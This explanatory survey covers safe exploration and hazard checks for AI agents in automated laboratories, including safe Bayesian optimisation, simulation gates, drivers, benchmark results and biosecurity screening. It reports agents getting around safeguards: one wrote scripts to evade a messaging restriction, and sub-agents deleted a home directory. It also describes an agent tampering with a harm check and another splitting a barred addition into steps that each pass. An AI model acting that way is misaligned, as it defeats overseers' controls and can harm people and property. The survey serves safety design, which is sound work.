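| How the software set β | Runs with a safety violation, average | Violations on the worst function, out of 10,000 | Runs that never started exploring |
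|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 2,862 | 1.93% |
| Newer formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 1,338 | 3.16% |
| Newer formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Newer formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

The count of 2,862 is for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is far lower. But a laboratory can't tell in advance which kind of function it has. The software had a valid Lipschitz constant in every case, so the violations came from error ranges that were too narrow.

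The newer formula needs no such enormous constants:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here B is an upper limit on the norm itself, R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and I and K are the matrices from the earlier Gaussian process formulas. This choice of β restores the guarantee if B is correct. But β can't be smaller than B, so a norm of 10 means subtracting at least ten standard deviations. That is why nearly a third of the runs with the correct norm never started.

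The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is, relative to the kernel. Suppose the kernel gives every design a variance of 1 and two neighbouring designs a correlation of 0.9. A function that has the value 10 at both designs has a norm of at least 10.3, but if its value is 10 at one and −10 at the other, the norm is at least 44.7, because such a sudden change is very unlikely under this kernel. A single steep drop can account for most of the norm, and it may be in a region the agent has never visited. Even exact values at any finite number of designs therefore give only a lower limit on the norm, but SafeOpt needs an upper limit.

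A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024), concludes that engineers can't at present derive a reliable upper limit on the norm from what they usually know about a system. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assume that the user knows the norm or a limit on it. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes the safety bounds as often conservative and dependent on a known or estimated norm and the right kernel.

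Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have used the rules of thumb successfully on real machines. The rules are a sensible choice if an unsafe run would only spoil a sample and the laboratory can adjust β after a few failures. If a single failure could injure someone, the laboratory cannot tune β by trial and error.

### Relying only on a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose removing the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization or LoSBO, uses a Gaussian process to choose among safe designs but decides which are safe by the arithmetic of the opening example. After a reading y at design x, it adds every design x′ for which

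y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L·d on the way to x′. If L and E are right and the starting designs are safe, the agent never runs an unsafe design, whatever its kernel, norm or β.

On the functions in the table, LoSBO had no violations, and 0.018% of its runs failed to start. Its final recommended design achieved 90.9% of the best possible improvement over the threshold, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. Because β no longer affects safety, LoSBO could use a constant β of 2.

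These results make the method look better than it would in a laboratory, because the researchers calculated each Lipschitz constant L from the true function and added 10%. A laboratory doesn't know the true function, so it has to get L another way. Suppose the agent in the opening example assumes that the margin falls by at most 1.5 per degree when it can fall by 3. From the same reading of 10 at 80 °C, it calculates that the margin at 86 °C will be at least 9 − 6 × 1.5 = 0. The true margin there could be 9 − 6 × 3 = −9. The agent would run the reaction based on a safety proof with a false assumption, and none of its readings so far would have contradicted that assumption.

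Setting L very high avoids this but slows the search. Suppose the margin actually falls by 1 per degree, so that the boundary is at 90 °C, and the readings are exact. An agent that assumes 3 per degree and always moves to the edge of its safe set reaches 87.8 °C after five more runs. One that assumes 6 per degree reaches 85.4 °C. Neither can go beyond 89 °C, because both have to allow for a measurement error of 1.

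A chemist can at least judge whether a slope limit is plausible. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners have to assess it case by case. Estimating it from experiments is circular, since those experiments would themselves have to be safe. Setting the limit is especially hard for a reaction that starts to heat itself, because its safety margin may shrink slowly over many degrees and then drop sharply. The limit has to allow for the sharp drop, which could make it too conservative to be useful elsewhere.

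The noise limit can also fail, because normally distributed errors, which most surrogate models assume, can exceed any finite E. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a nearly optimal reachable design. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases, although they saw none.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown as well. They keep SafeOpt's error ranges but estimate the norm during the campaign. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms makes a first estimate. The software then generates many random functions that fit the readings so far and averages their norms. It adds a margin to this average because the sample is finite, and checks that the network's estimate is at least as large as the total.

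When there are few readings, the random functions can vary widely between them, so the estimate is cautious. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the method required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for the region around earlier experiments, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere. This lets the agent explore that region faster.

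PACSBO replaces the known norm with the assumption that the true function's norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Generating more random functions makes the average more precise but can't show that the true function resembles them. Tokmak and colleagues say that the assumption can fail, particularly when the true norm is very large and there are few readings. Both conditions hold when the function drops suddenly beyond the safety boundary.

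In one simulation, they gave both algorithms settings that made the function seem smoother than it was. SafeOpt, which assumed a norm of 0.4 when the true norm was 2, ran unsafe experiments, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe. They also used PACSBO to tune the controller of a physical pendulum that has to balance upright. It had no failures, though the test covered only 15 samples. They leave a safety proof for the complete algorithm to future work. Others are also working on estimating the norm, as in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

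### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the shape of the safety function in exchange for allowing some unsafe runs. The user sets a tolerated rate of unsafe runs, such as 10%, and the algorithm keeps adjusting β to stay within that rate.

It keeps a running score D, which rises after an unsafe run and falls after a safe one:

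D_new = D + η(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the last run was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is a target slightly below the tolerated rate. β is 0 while D is zero or less, and grows without limit as D rises towards 1. When D is 1 or above, the agent may run only its starting designs, which can't add a violation.

In a campaign of 50 runs with a tolerated rate of 10%, η = 2 and D starting at 0, the target a is about 0.071. If the first run is unsafe, D rises to 1.86 and the agent must use its starting designs for the next seven runs. It has to use them for only one run if the first unsafe run comes after six safe ones. No more than five of the 50 runs can be unsafe, however badly the surrogate model fits.

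The guarantee is strong but may not be the one a laboratory wants. When β is 0, the agent ignores its uncertainty and treats any design with a predicted margin of zero or more as safe. It therefore treats the five violations as an allowance. A slightly overheated sample also counts the same as a burst reactor. The method suits experiments where a failure wastes a sample or an hour, but it doesn't help if the first violation could end the campaign.

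The version described so far needs exact safety readings. When readings are noisy, Zhang and colleagues count a run as unsafe if its reading is too close to the threshold. The limit then holds with a chosen probability if the noise is independent between runs and the user either knows how often large errors occur or has samples to estimate this from.

In a test of the noisy version on a simulated chemical reactor, the agent chose a temperature between 140 and 200 °C and an acidity. The method met its safety requirement at every noise level. SafeOpt, whose target was no violations and which used an assumed norm, met that target only when the noise was large, because noise widened its error ranges. "Unsafe" in this test meant that the reaction's selectivity fell below its yield. No dangerous reaction was involved, so the test shows only that the method can control how often a chemical simulation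 breaks a rule.

### Why unlimited exploration ends in ruin

The methods so far all limit what the agent may try. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines an agent with no such limits, meant to eventually become optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate.

Such an agent can never stop experimenting. Suppose it has avoided one action for a long time because the results were poor. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but will give a high reward for that action from tomorrow. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the action occasionally, forever. The same reasoning applies to every action and every sequence of actions, including destructive ones.

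If each attempt has at least a fixed chance of causing disaster, endless attempts make disaster certain. With a 1% chance each time, the probability of at least one disaster is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation.

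The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent in heaven could safely stop exploring. The definition of optimality also covers an agent that has wrecked its laboratory, if nothing it could do from then on would improve matters.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state back to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have led the field "entirely astray" in designing exploration for dangerous environments. The assumption fails in a laboratory with one irreplaceable sample.

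The theorem is about agents that become optimal in every computable environment, and no laboratory needs such an agent. It does not apply to SafeOpt, which excludes most environments at the start by assuming limits on the unknown function's norm and slope, and which seeks only the best design it can safely reach. The assumptions that practitioners find hard to justify are therefore essential to avoiding the theorem's conclusion. The theorem also concerns an endless future and does not give the probability of an accident within 50 runs.

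Being "incapacitated" may also be less serious than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent that can't destroy itself must have lost much of its ability, but they grant that this isn't true of a chess program. A laboratory could reasonably want its agent to be like the chess program. If the heater physically can't exceed 85 °C, the agent is unable from the start to cause an explosion that needs 90 °C, but it can explore everything else.

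Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and has the same long-run guarantees as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to explore when the expected information gain is high.

### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent that can't rule out harm might still be able to put an upper limit on how likely it is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action before it is taken and rejecting it if the probability of harm could be too high. The true probability depends on which theory of the world is right, but the agent has only a set of theories, weighted by how likely each one is. Averaging over them can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts.

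Their remedy is to look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The software multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the limit. Here is an invented example for a hotter version of a familiar recipe:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat is harmless | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
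| Heat sometimes cracks the tube | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| Heat usually bursts the tube | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The average chance of harm is about 1.4%, so a laboratory that accepts up to 5% would allow the run based on that average. But the check rejects the run because the theory with the largest product predicts a 90% chance of harm. If other evidence later lowers the third theory's weight to 0.01% and the second's to 1%, the first theory has the largest product and the check's upper limit on the chance of harm drops to 0.1%. That evidence has to come from safer experiments or existing records, because the check prevents the agent from running the hot recipe to gather it.

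Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this limit is never below the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory ends up with the largest weight as results accumulate. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

The result holds only if the true theory is on a finite or countable list and starts with a weight above zero. It also assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which isn't the case when an agent picks each experiment based on the last. A second version of the bound drops that assumption. The result also doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the example, if the tube usually bursts but early results happened to favour the first theory, the check could approve the run with a stated limit of 0.1%.

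Bengio and colleagues present the bounds as a step towards a working safeguard. They say it still needs a definition of harm, data about harm, and a good enough approximation of the weights. They also point out that an agent could tamper with the check by seeking out states in which harm occurs but is not recorded.

They suggest a way to relax the condition that the true theory is on the list. If the true theory is missing, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to it, and these can take its place in the convergence result. But closeness here means how well a theory predicts the data collected so far, so a theory can match every run below 85 °C and still be badly wrong about 90 °C.

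## Rules and hazard checks that bar experiments

An agent can learn a safety limit only if each run shows how close it came to the limit and the laboratory can withstand an occasional mistake. Otherwise, a person has to set the limit before the campaign starts.

Small risks add up over many experiments. If each experiment has a 0.1% chance of starting a fire, the chance of at least one fire in 2,000 experiments is 86%. A laboratory could accept a 0.1% rate of spoiled samples, but not of fires.

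Other hazards don't appear in the agent's data. A spectrometer that measures yield doesn't detect toxic gas leaving the flask, so a surrogate model fitted to yields could give a high score to a recipe that releases the gas. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes a milder case in which an automated synthesis made both its intended product and a by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the agent was planning its next reactions with the wrong information about what was in the flask. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists similar problems in biology, including contamination and sample mix-ups.

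### From proposal to experiment

Suppose an agent proposes adding an ingredient to a flask and heating it to 75 °C. Five kinds of check can stop the run:

| Check | Example of a reason to stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted methods and ranges | The approved limit is 70 °C | Two permitted steps that are dangerous together |
| Chemical compatibility | The flask holds something that reacts with the ingredient | A bottle with the wrong label |
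| Live equipment state | The heater's calibration has expired | Anything that no sensor measures |
| Simulation | The mixture would briefly reach 120 °C | Physics that the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware interlock | A cut-out switches the heater off at 90 °C | Every hazard except overheating |

Unlike limits written only in a language model's prompt, these safeguards don't depend on the agent following instructions. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering, one developer described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. These are anecdotes about software, but they support the study's advice to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt.

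PUDA (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses drivers to limit what an agent can do during an experiment. A driver is a small program, written and reviewed by engineers, that gives an instrument a fixed set of commands, such as "dispense" or "move". The agent can choose a command and fill in the values, but it can't rewrite the driver. PUDA checks that the command exists, that the required inputs are present and of the right type, and that the values are in range. Between experiments an agent may help improve a driver, but the new version needs a review before other agents can use it.

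These checks test each command separately, so an agent could dispense 8 ml of acid and then 8 ml of bleach into the same flask, with both volumes in range, and produce chlorine gas. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA doesn't certify chemical safety, which they leave to interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. Several physical laboratories have used PUDA to handle samples, make materials and measure devices. The paper doesn't report how many dangerous commands PUDA stopped, and PUDA's simulator is still future work.

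### Checking the state of the laboratory

A safe command can become dangerous when conditions in the laboratory change. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and agents describe the experiment they want, and that software turn the description into instrument commands. Before the run, the software checks the description for values out of range or steps in the wrong order. During the run, it checks again against a live record of the laboratory. For example, it allows a request to heat something to 80 °C only if the heater is free, within its safe range and properly calibrated.

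Some hazards don't appear in any instrument's interface. Spinning a sample in a centrifuge can release an aerosol, and the danger depends on what the sample is and whether someone sealed the rotor. A plate heat sealer can still burn a person after its program has finished. Yang and colleagues want the laboratory record to include such facts, so that the software can require a sealed rotor or a cooling period. Someone still has to enter these facts or install a sensor to record them.

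Instruments also differ in their built-in protections. Many centrifuges won't spin with the lid open, even if the software sends a start command. Some incubators only raise an alarm, and the run continues if the control program doesn't respond. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the instrument or its control program protects against each hazard.

Yang and colleagues installed their system in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. It measured how well lithium sulfate solutions of six concentrations conduct ions, and the results agreed with earlier studies. This shows that the software can run a real experiment, but the researchers didn't introduce faults or submit unsafe requests, so nobody yet knows how many the checks would catch.

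### Rehearsing the experiment in software

VERID, a Google system that keeps a digital model of the laboratory, copies that model before each block of a protocol and runs the block on the copy. In one physical test by Delley and colleagues, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent immediately changed its plan to seven tips.

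The new plan avoided a collision but led to the carryover error described earlier, which the simulator missed because it tracked volumes and shapes but not dye clinging to plastic. VERID also has rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but the tests used only coloured water, so no such combination arose.

Safe-SDL would put a similar rehearsal inside a stricter procedure. The software logs the agent's request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole run, tests the simulation against the limits, and only then starts the hardware. Afterwards it confirms that the result matches the plan. The limits make up an operational design domain, a term borrowed from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. If x is the state of the laboratory, the domain is

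C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i }

where each cᵢ is one limit. With a maximum temperature of 80 °C and a maximum pressure of 3 bar, c₁ is the temperature minus 80 and c₂ is the pressure minus 3. One positive value is enough to bar the run, however good the others are.

The simulation has to cover the whole run because conditions can become dangerous partway through even if the start and end are safe. In Safe-SDL's main example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the plan, and the agent changes it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Slower addition gives the cooling system more time to remove the heat. To use invented figures, if the reaction gives off 60 kilojoules in one minute, the system has to remove heat at 1,000 watts, compared with about 33 watts if the same heat is spread over 30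 minutes.

*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it, and leaves deployment results to later versions. The framework is best read as a design, since nobody has tested it as a whole, although parts of it exist in other systems.

### Slowing down near a limit

A check made before the run can't help if a reaction starts to overheat halfway through. For this, *Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions, an established method in control theory that limits how fast a system may approach a boundary. Let h be the remaining margin, which is zero at the boundary. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

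dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the margin is 20 degrees, so the temperature may rise by up to 2 °C a minute. At 75 °C it may rise by 0.5 °C a minute, and at 80 °C it may not rise at all. If the agent asks for 3 °C a minute at 60 °C, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted command, which is 2 °C a minute. As with any run that departs from its design, the agent then needs a record of the actual temperatures.

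The guarantee holds only if the equipment is powerful enough. Suppose that at 75 °C the reaction heats itself by 4 °C a minute. To limit the net rise to 0.5 °C a minute, the controller has to cool the mixture by 3.5 °C a minute. If the cooler can lower the temperature by only 2 °C a minute, no permitted command exists and the mixture may go past 80 °C. Engineers have to set the boundary low enough for the cooler to keep the mixture within the limit, so they need to know how fast the reaction can heat itself. For new chemistry they often won't know, and *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions until someone has measured it.

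Some processes are too fast for this kind of control. One method of making materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such processes, it is safer to limit the available energy in advance. Relief valves and rupture disks protect high-pressure equipment in a similar way, and they work even when all the software has failed.

### When several checks fail together

*Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause harm without getting past several independent layers of protection, but the layers may not be independent. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of hazards. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same hazard one time in 1,000. But if all three rely on an inventory that is wrong about a flask's contents 2% of the time, they will all miss the same hazard about 2.1% of the time, which is 21 times as often. A thermal cut-out with its own sensor doesn't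 rely on the inventory, so it is worth having even when the software seems thorough.

*Safe-SDL* also suggests giving a system more autonomy after a record of operations without incidents, typically hundreds of them. That is too few to rule out rare accidents. After 300 operations without an incident, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 20 incidents in 2,000 experiments. Increasing autonomy this way makes more sense when the possible failures are minor. The proposal also automatically reduces autonomy after an incident, which is sensible in any case.

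### How well models recognise hazards

It would be convenient if the language model that plans an experiment could also spot the danger in it. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks. The models saw pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Each task belonged to one of four levels, and each level called for a different response:

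| Level | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Harmless | Carry on |
| S1 | Low risk | Check or correct the action |
| S2 | Moderate risk | Stop and alert a person |
| S3 | High risk | Refuse |

The models answered multiple-choice questions and also wrote their own answers, in which they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the hazard and plan a safe course of action. The safety score averages the measures from the written part. The last column shows how often a model or person underestimated the risk at levels S2 and S3:

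| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in the field | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |

Of the models in the main comparison, o3 did best on the multiple-choice questions but underestimated nearly half of the serious risks. A laboratory that chose a model by its score on a written safety exam could therefore end up with one that underestimates serious risks. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions, the models did substantially worse on the safety measures.

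The safety score probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. It partly measures agreement with lists that human annotators wrote, so a model can lose points for dividing up the hazards differently. GPT-4o also graded some of the answers. These scoring problems are less likely to explain the underestimation rates. Newer models are now available, so a laboratory should repeat the test with the model it plans to use.

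Even a model that misses a quarter of serious risks can be a useful extra check, as long as it can only stop runs and can't overrule another check. It could catch some hazards that the fixed rules missed, and its mistakes would delay work instead of causing accidents.

### Experiments with dangerous results

The dangers discussed so far come from experiments going wrong, but an experiment that goes as planned can also produce a dangerous substance or dangerous knowledge.

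An objective that rewards only information has no penalty for producing dangerous knowledge. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of two changes to a pesticide makes it less toxic to people. A decisive experiment yields one bit of information. The same result also shows which change makes the pesticide more toxic, and Lindley's formula assigns it the same value whatever anyone intends to do with it. The formula may even assign higher values to experiments on dangerous subjects. Where researchers have avoided a subject out of caution, there are few results, so the agent's error ranges are wide and the expected information gain is high.

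The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for risk:

score(x) = EIG(x) − λR(x)

Suppose λ is 1, a risky experiment has R = 0.5 and a gain of 1.2 bits, and a harmless one has a gain of 0.6 bits. The risky experiment scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. If λ is 2, its score drops to 0.2, but a different experiment with the same risk and a gain of 2 bits would score 1, which is still higher than the harmless one. A λ high enough to prevent every such trade amounts to a ban, and an explicit ban is easier to check.

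The agent also can't find the boundary of dangerous knowledge by approaching it carefully, because no instrument measures how close a result is to it and nobody can undo a discovery. Several harmless-looking experiments may also add up to a dangerous result, so someone should review the aim of the whole campaign as well as the individual runs. The agent should stop and alert a person if a result takes the work in a direction nobody expected.

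The simplest check for dangerous substances is to look them up in a list. When someone asks for a way to make a molecule, *ChemCrow* (2023), an early chemistry agent, automatically looks up the molecule's registry number in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and in a list of precursors from the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. It stops immediately if it finds a match. This rule is easy to audit, but it covers only the listed substances.

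Nanowerk (2025) describes a different safeguard, SciGuard, an agent that considers the user's apparent intent and consults safety databases and regulations before deciding whether to allow an answer. SciGuard can cover cases that no list anticipates, but its judgement can be wrong. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes a third approach in CLAIRify, which restricts the order of the steps in a synthesis. This addresses accidents rather than misuse. A laboratory could reasonably use all three and treat the list as not open to argument.

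### AutoDNA and the limits of execution checks

The difference between preventing accidents and preventing misuse became a public issue in November 2026, when *Nature* published a paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments with DNA and related molecules. According to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), one demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly in 11,382 hardware operations. The software checks programs and tracks the state of the instruments throughout.

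In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) explains that AutoDNA tests instrument code in a simulation before running it. This test might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but it doesn't assess whether anyone should do the experiment. James Zou made this distinction in a commentary published with the paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Better execution checks would make a harmful experiment more likely to succeed.

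The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether the laboratory has enough human oversight, because a person who sets up a run is "not in the loop" afterwards. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the paper, largely conceded the point, replying that such a laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

The demonstrations don't show that AutoDNA is dangerous. They involved no cells or animals, and people built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. Turner notes that the paper doesn't establish that a novice could do dangerous work with AutoDNA. He recommends screening experiments before they run, controlling who has access, recording who authorised what, and testing whether the screening catches prohibited requests when an agent can act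 as well as write.

Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the screening stops 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it will stop about 51, of which only about one is dangerous. A reviewer who sees fifty false alarms in a row may approve the next flagged request without much thought. A laboratory that does a narrow range of work can reduce the problem by approving that range in advance and sending only departures from it to a specialist.

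### Where official rules fit badly

Most official rules assume that a person describes the work before it starts. The US workplace standard for laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450, which Sun and colleagues used to define their safety criteria, requires employers to keep a written chemical hygiene plan that specifies, among other things, which operations need prior approval. An agent can come up with an operation overnight that the plan doesn't cover, so the software needs a default for such cases, and the safe default is to wait for a person.

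US institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for work with engineered DNA have long had to send that work to a biosafety committee. A committee can review an agent's objective, materials and methods, but it can't meet every time the agent revises its plan, so it would have to decide in advance which changes require another review.

Screening of DNA orders usually happens at the company that makes the DNA. AutoDNA can synthesise DNA itself, so the laboratory would need its own screening before synthesis. Delley and colleagues propose a gateway that would recognise when a protocol makes DNA or RNA and send the sequence for screening. They haven't built this part, but they recommend screening tools that consider what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles a known threat.

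Another reason chemical weapons law is difficult to turn into a filter is that it depends on intended use. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for a prohibited purpose, even if it isn't on the schedules, and it allows some scheduled chemicals for legitimate purposes. *Safe-SDL* suggests converting regulations into limits that software can enforce. That works well for a numerical limit, such as a fire code's cap on stored solvent, but software can't determine a chemical's intended use from its molecular structure.

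Rules also change, so each rule in a filter should have a named person responsible for keeping it current. In May 2025, a US executive order called for new versions of both the federal policy on dangerous biological research and the framework for screening DNA orders. A laboratory that had built the 2024 versions into its software would have needed to revise that software.

### What a ban does to the agent's choices

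If a filter only rejects proposals, the agent may make plans that depend on experiments it can't run. In the earlier example, the agent has two runs to find out whether two catalyst samples came from the same supplier, and identifying both samples would give one bit. Suppose the filter bars the test that identifies the second sample because that test needs a hazardous reagent. An agent that doesn't know this will use its first run to identify the first sample, which gives zero bits, and the filter will refuse its next request. The agent can then use its remaining run on test Z, the crude comparison, and gain 0.214 bits. An agent that knew about the ban from the start would run test Z twice and gain 0.375 bits.

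The agent should be able to check whether a design is permitted before it plans, and be told why if it isn't. VERID's agent could switch to seven tips because it learned that eight were too wide. Filters against misuse are an exception, since a detailed reason could help someone get around them. When one of these filters blocks an experiment, the agent may need to know only that the experiment is barred and that a person has been told.

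The software also needs a separate label for refusals, so that it doesn't record a barred design as a poor result and repeat the mistake of the droplet campaign.

Repeated proposals at the edge of the permitted region deserve the overseer's attention. Suppose the permitted range is 40 °C to 80 °C, and 12 of the last 20 proposals were between 78 °C and 80 °C. That is 5% of the range, so a random search would have put about one proposal there. The agent's predictions help explain the excess. If the predicted yields are high and still rising at 80 °C, the best recipe may lie beyond the limit. A chemist can then decide whether the limit was cautious or essential, and any change should go through the same approval as the original limit. If the predicted yields are ordinary but the error ranges are wide, the agent is probably just exploring, because there are no results from beyond the limit to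 narrow them.

A third, more worrying pattern is that the agent splits a barred step into smaller steps that each pass the check. Suppose the limit is 10 ml per addition, and after one refusal the agent proposes two additions of 8 ml to the same flask. Both are allowed, but together they defeat the purpose of the limit. The agent may only be following the rule as written. The overseer should pause the campaign, replace the limit with one on the total volume, and check earlier runs for other additions that the old limit allowed but the new one would bar.
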